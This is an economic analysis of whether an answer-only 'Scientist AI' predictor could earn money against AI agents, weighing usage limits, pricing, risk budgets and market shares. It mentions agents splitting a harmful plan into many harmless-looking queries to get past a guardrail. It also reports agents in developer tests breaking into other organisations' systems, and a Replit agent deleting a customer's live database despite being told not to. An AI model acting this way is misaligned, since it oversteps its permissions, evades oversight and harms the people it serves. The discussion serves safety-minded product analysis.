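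The predictor could also learn from its mistakes, but only between versions, because Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed results of one version's answers to the data for a later training run. They rule out choosing between candidate versions by how well each performs after release. Suppose a developer has two finished predictors that fit the data equally well, and customers' agents complete 70% of their tasks with one and 80% with the other. A company that followed the rules for Scientist AI could not use those results to choose which one to sell, as an ordinary company would.

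The best records are also private. Anthropic and OpenAI can learn from how their own agents perform, as far as customers' contracts allow, while LawZero would have to buy such records, persuade companies to share them or generate its own.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of agents' success comes from this training. A researcher could test two versions of a model on the same tasks with the same scaffold. One version would be trained by practice on long tasks, and the other would be trained with the same amount of computing to predict recorded tasks. If the second did nearly as well as the first, an answer-only system could support competitive agents. If it did much worse, customers would still build agents from it, but mainly for short or simple jobs, and would buy agents for other jobs elsewhere.

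### What would limits on use do to sales?

Because customers can build agents themselves, a company that sells only answers can earn money from agents without building them. It would charge for each query, and one agent task could bring in as much revenue as several hundred questions from people. But, like the guardrail's sales, this income would rise and fall with demand for agents. If 80% of a seller's revenue came from agents, as 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter do, its revenue would fall by 40% if that demand halved. The seller would also have to compete with models whose makers trained them to act.

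A seller that believed agents were dangerous might not want revenue from customers who turn its question-answering system into one. It could forbid agents in its contracts, limit the number of queries or charge high prices, but each of these would also drive away other customers.

A seller that banned agents in its contract would lose most of the revenue in this example. To make up for the loss, it would have to charge the remaining customers five times as much without losing any of them. Banning all software that acts on the answers would also exclude banks that automatically block suspicious card payments, and those banks are among the best customers for predictions.

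A ban is also hard to enforce because the seller sees only the queries. Ten thousand unrelated questions about insurance claims look different from 400 questions in which each group of eight builds on the last, but a customer could disguise the pattern or spread the queries over several accounts. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who break its terms, so contracts alone evidently don't stop determined users.

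A limit of 100 queries a day would hardly affect a person with twenty questions. An agent that needed 400 queries to finish a task would take four days, which is too slow for most software work but acceptable for chasing an invoice. The insurer with 10,000 claims would need more than three months. The seller could exempt customers it had checked, if it could afford the staff to check them.

High prices would drive away agents that do small, harmless jobs but not the ones that can do the most damage. At $1 a query, 400 queries would cost $400, and no sensible owner would pay that to collect $4,000 a little sooner. For an investment fund with $50 million at stake, the same $400 would be negligible.

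The guardrail could take over part of this work. In an example from LawZero, it withholds an answer about making a deadly toxin because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to harm. But an agent could split a harmful plan into 400 questions that each look safe. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect, and suggest a risk budget that the system uses up as it answers.

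Suppose the budget lets all the answers given to one customer raise the log-odds of a harm by a total of 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Someone who asks ten questions could use 0.1 on each, but an agent that asks 400 could use only 0.0025 on each, which raises the odds by about 0.25%. The system would refuse the agent much more often, and the agent's owner might well switch to a competitor that answered every time.

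A seller could also permit agents only if it could inspect the scaffold. This would fit the theory of Bengio and colleagues, which requires scaffolds to choose by explicit, audited criteria. Large companies already accept audits of software that handles payments or medical records, but a small business that wanted help with its invoices would probably choose an agent it could start using the same afternoon.

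All these limits depend on the seller running the model on its own computers. If the seller released the model for anyone to download, as a publicly funded laboratory might want to, customers could build whatever agents they liked and would owe the seller nothing.

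## How much of what agents earn could an answer-only system take?

An answer-only system could probably take little of what agents earn. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $77.3 billion a year on AI applications, and a good answer-only system might compete for $20 billion to $40 billion of that. But chatbots already earn most of that $20 billion to $40 billion for answers and drafts. In coding tools, where agents are strongest, the answer-only share might be $1.7 billion to $8.5 billion of the $34.0 billion spent.

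### What people ask chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model classified one message from each conversation as "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (requesting a product such as an email or a piece of code) or "expressing" (neither).

| | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
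|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Messages about work | 35% | 56% | 9% |

Asking was growing faster than doing, and users rated the answers to their questions more highly.

Little of the "doing" required an agent. About 35% of all work messages asked for writing, and two thirds of writing requests, at work and elsewhere, were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. When an owner pastes in a payment reminder and asks for a firmer tone, the request counts as "doing", but the owner still has to send the email. An answer-only system that wrote drafts could therefore have handled these writing requests as well as the roughly 35% of messages that were questions, for a total of at least 70% of work messages. One that gave only explanations and probabilities, as Bengio describes Scientist AI, could have handled only the questions.

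Work and private use still differed in 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, where "asking" is still the largest category. These figures cover only plans that individuals manage, not company accounts or Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges.

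Shares of messages are also a poor guide to shares of spending. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks to June 11, 2026. At organisations outside OpenAI, 17.3% of active users used Codex, but it produced 63.3% of the output tokens. The average Codex user therefore got eight to ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average ChatGPT user got from ChatGPT. Among individuals, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens. As on OpenRouter, token shares overstate how often people choose agents.

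A minority of heavy users also has a growing influence on total spending. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers used 8.3 times as many output tokens per person in June as companies in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. A seller that lost the heavy users could therefore lose most of the spending, even if it kept most of the people who use AI at work.

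### Handing over a task doesn't always require an agent

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, sorts conversations into "automation", where the user hands over a task with little further input, and "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. Augmentation accounted for 53% of conversations on Claude's website and apps in February 2026, up from 52% in November, according to PPC Land. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automation in September 2025.

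The index behind that 77% measures how closely people want to be involved in a task, not whether the task needs an agent. One of Anthropic's examples of automation is the instruction to translate a document, which a chatbot can follow without acting on anything. A programmer who corrects Claude Code twenty times during a task is collaborating, even though Claude Code is an agent. Many of those who delegate would be satisfied with a system that only returned text.

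Experience doesn't seem to make people hand over everything, either. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and revised more than newer users. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, in Claude's own assessment. But coding was moving from the chat product to Claude Code and other automated tools at the time, so the experienced users who stayed in chat may be the ones who like working that way.

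### What chatbots are worth to people who pay little or nothing

Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of at least $97 billion in 2024. The estimate comes from choice experiments, in which a person might choose between keeping access to chatbots for a month and giving it up for $50. By varying the amount, researchers can work out what access is worth to people.

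Consumers worldwide paid about $2 billion for ChatGPT that year, and the American surplus alone was nearly fifty times that amount. Agents were hardly on sale in 2024, so almost all of this value came from systems that returned text. This is the best evidence that answer-only AI can be very valuable without agents.

The surplus estimate is much weaker evidence of what a seller could collect. Someone who values chatbots at $100 a month but can choose between three good free ones has no reason to pay $100 for any of them. People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so estimates based on giving up access can exceed what anyone would spend. If a seller could collect 5% of the surplus, it would earn almost $5 billion a year from American consumers, perhaps mostly through advertising.

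### Coding tools before and after agents

Coding offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of answer-only AI and agents. GitHub Copilot, which went on sale in 2022, originally suggested the next few lines of a program and later added a chat window for questions. The programmer decided what to accept, so it was close to an answer-only product. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, told investors in January 2024 that Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers. At list prices of $10 a month for individuals and $19 for businesses, those subscriptions would bring in roughly $160 million to $300 million a year.

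Businesses now spend more than a hundred times Copilot's 2024 revenue on coding tools. Menlo Ventures reports that the part of the market outside the AI laboratories grew 2.9-fold in a year to $10 billion, which implies about $3.4 billion in 2025. With the laboratories' own agents included, the market grew almost eightfold, from about $4.4 billion to $34.0 billion. Copilot had competitors in 2024, so comparing current spending with its revenue alone exaggerates the growth, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

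Much of the difference comes from how much a single customer can spend. A subscription at $19 a month brings in $228 a year per programmer. By April 2026, the software company that set out to double its output was spending $856 a month per programmer on Claude Code, or about $10,300 a year, which is 45 times as much. A programmer can read only so many suggestions in a day, but an agent can keep using tokens while the programmer does something else.

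Programmers kept asking questions after agents arrived. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, requests for technical help, which include programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages. But total messages grew almost sixfold, so technical requests rose from roughly 54 million a day to 130 million. Agents seem to have added to the use of answers more than they replaced it, at least until mid-2025.

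### How much of the growth comes from autonomy?

Between 2024 and 2026, models improved and prices fell while tools gained the ability to act. Claude Opus 4.5, released before the jump in agent traffic on OpenRouter, was better than its predecessor and cost a third as much per token. Nobody can tell from the jump alone how much of it was due to quality, price or the agents themselves.

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index partly separates autonomy from the quality of the model. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

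Claude Code also used Anthropic's most capable models much more often, so better models might have explained the gap. But among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-priced model, Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher, so the product seems to matter even when the model is the same. However, people who wanted to delegate probably chose Claude Code. The comparison also measures behaviour rather than how much people would pay.

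Johnston and colleagues describe a comparison of Perplexity's search product with its more autonomous product, Computer, on matched tasks. Computer did more of the work, reduced the time tasks took and led people to attempt a wider range of them. This supports the claim that autonomy has value of its own, but it doesn't measure that value in money.

Use has grown much faster than the value of each task. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, from freelance job postings, that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. Claude Code's run-rate revenue rose about 150% in the first four of those months. Most of the added revenue must have come from more people giving it more work, or from tasks that used more tokens.

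Menlo's figures allow a crude estimate of how much of the coding market is due to autonomy. Independent coding tools had access to many of the same models as the laboratories' agents, and their sales grew 2.9-fold. If the whole coding market had grown at that rate, it would have reached about $13 billion instead of $34 billion. The other $21 billion would then be due to autonomy and any other advantages the laboratories have, such as being able to charge less for their own agents than a rival pays for the model. Because many independent tools are agents too, the $13 billion is best read as a generous upper limit on demand for answers.

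### An estimate of what answers could keep

The estimate below multiplies Menlo's figure for each market by the share that an answer-only product might keep. The shares are assumptions.

| Market | Annual spending | Assumed share | Answer-only revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 5–25% | $1.7–8.5 billion |
| Chatbots | $25.0 billion | 60–90% | $15.0–22.5 billion |
| Other applications | $18.3 billion | 20–50% | $3.7–9.2 billion |
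| Total | $77.3 billion | 26–52% | $20.4–40.2 billion |

At Copilot's old price of $19 a month, an answer-only coding system would need 7.5 million paying programmers to earn $1.7 billion a year, which is plausible. To earn $8.5 billion, it would need 37 million, which is close to common estimates of the number of professional programmers in the world. The seller could charge more for better answers, but competition from agents would limit how much more. The lower half of the range is therefore easier to believe.

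Two figures give a rough check on the range assumed for chatbots, and both fall inside it. Chatterji and colleagues found that questions and writing together made up about 70% of work messages to ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues found that 78% of exchanges with ChatGPT in June 2026 used no outside tool. Some of the tools used in the other 22% only looked things up.

But companies buy chatbots as subscriptions, so they can't switch suppliers for just 22% of their exchanges. Suppose three of a firm's ten employees often want the chatbot to fill in a spreadsheet or send a message. If the firm wants one product for everybody, the answer-only seller loses all ten subscriptions. The share of revenue it kept could therefore be far below the share of questions it could answer.

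The evidence is thinnest for the other applications, which include healthcare, legal work and customer support. Legal work looks the most favourable to an answer-only system, because people in legal jobs at organisations outside OpenAI still got 82% of their output tokens from ChatGPT rather than Codex. That would justify a share well above 50%.

It may not last, though. OpenAI's own legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits and received training, so other companies will probably move more slowly. Menlo reports that Harvey and Legora, which make software for lawyers, have rebuilt their contract review around agents' new abilities. The assumed range of 20% to 50% allows for some of this change.

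The share for chatbots affects the total most, since chatbots supply 74% of the low total and 56% of the high one. Raising that share from 60% to 90% adds $7.5 billion, while going from the low to the high end of the range adds $6.8 billion for coding and $5.5 billion for other applications. Each percentage point has a larger effect in coding, however, because the coding market is larger. An error of ten percentage points changes the total by $3.4 billion for coding and $2.5 billion for chatbots.

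The estimate also depends on what the product can write. If the product gave only explanations and probabilities, and kept 35% of the chatbot market to match the share of questions in chatbot use at work, the total would fall to between $14 billion and $26 billion.

Because chatbots' share is large, the total of $20 billion to $40 billion overstates what an answer-only system could take from agents. Applying the coding shares to the laboratories' own agents alone gives $1.2 billion to $6 billion of their $24 billion. Most of the rest of the total would come from existing chatbots, which would compete for it.

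The real figure could be higher, because Menlo's application market leaves out consumer subscriptions, advertising, what developers pay for direct access to models, and the older predictive software that banks and shops buy. It could also be lower, because the estimate assumes that answers keep selling at today's prices. At Anthropic, a typical explanation for work uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while a conversation that builds an application uses more than three times as many as the median. A company that earns its money from agents could therefore afford to give explanations away.

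Even without a price war, one seller would need about a third of this market under the high estimate, or two thirds under the low one, to cover development costs like Anthropic's, which are roughly $13 billion a year. It would need more to pay for the computers that serve its customers.

### Do the risks of agents push buyers towards answers?

Agents can cause losses that answers alone can't, which could make an answer-only system the better choice. Suppose an agent saves a company $5,000 a month and costs $1,000, while an answer-only system saves $2,000 and costs $200. After costs, the agent saves $2,200 more a month, or $26,400 a year. If its worst mistake would cost $500,000, the company should choose the answer-only system when the chance of that mistake is above about 5.3% a year.

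The decision also depends on insurance. If an insurer covered the whole loss for $10,000 a year, the agent would still be the better choice by $16,400. If the insurer refused, a large company could bear the risk itself, but a small one that couldn't survive the loss might sensibly choose an answer-only system even if the chance of that loss were 1%.

Some insurers have begun refusing to cover generative AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by Verisk, to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from it. The clauses apply to the output of chatbots and agents alike, so they give buyers little reason to prefer one to the other. Other insurers now sell cover designed for agents, in some cases after testing the agents, which makes agents easier to adopt.

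An answer-only system doesn't free its owner from liability either. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. But the sum was small, about C$800, and because the chatbot had only answered a question, the passenger had to act on the answer before it could cost him anything. An agent with access to the booking system could have made the same mistake with thousands of refunds before anyone noticed.

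The most serious incidents of 2026 happened mainly during the developers' own work. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents in tests had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and both companies paused some of their work. Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. Anthropic earned more than half of its nine-month revenue between July and September, when many of the disclosures came out. Its growth had slowed by September, but there are other explanations. A buyer may also reasonably see an agent that handles invoices as different from one trained to attack computers.

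An incident at Replit, which sells a coding agent, is closer to what an ordinary buyer might fear. In July 2025, the agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to make any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised several remedies, including a mode in which the agent would only chat and plan. The incident evidently revealed some demand for an answer-only product, which Replit itself set out to supply.

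Other coding agents, including Claude Code, have a similar planning mode. A cautious buyer can therefore use an agent only for answers on sensitive work and let it act on other work, without paying a second supplier. There is no well-known case of a company abandoning agents for a separate answer-only product because of an accident or an insurance exclusion. Clinics and lenders buy systems that only advise or predict, but many started doing so before agents were available, so their choice isn't evidence that they were avoiding agents.

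Every company that uses agents heavily also has the more ordinary cost of supervising them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

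This shortage of attention favours a predictor that could identify which twenty of an agent's thousand actions an employee should check. Like LawZero's guardrail, such a product would sell to companies that had already decided to use agents. The shortage doesn't favour answers in general, because people have to read answers too, and then act on them.

Those companies may also find it hard to go back. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. If a company has given its former invoice clerk other work, it can't replace the agent with a system that only drafts reminders unless somebody has time to send them.

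Switching off an agent's tools in a planning mode doesn't undo its training, so any goals the model has acquired could still influence its advice. A buyer worried about this would have a reason to pay for a Scientist AI, a predictor without goals, provided the seller could show that a competitor's answers were less honest.
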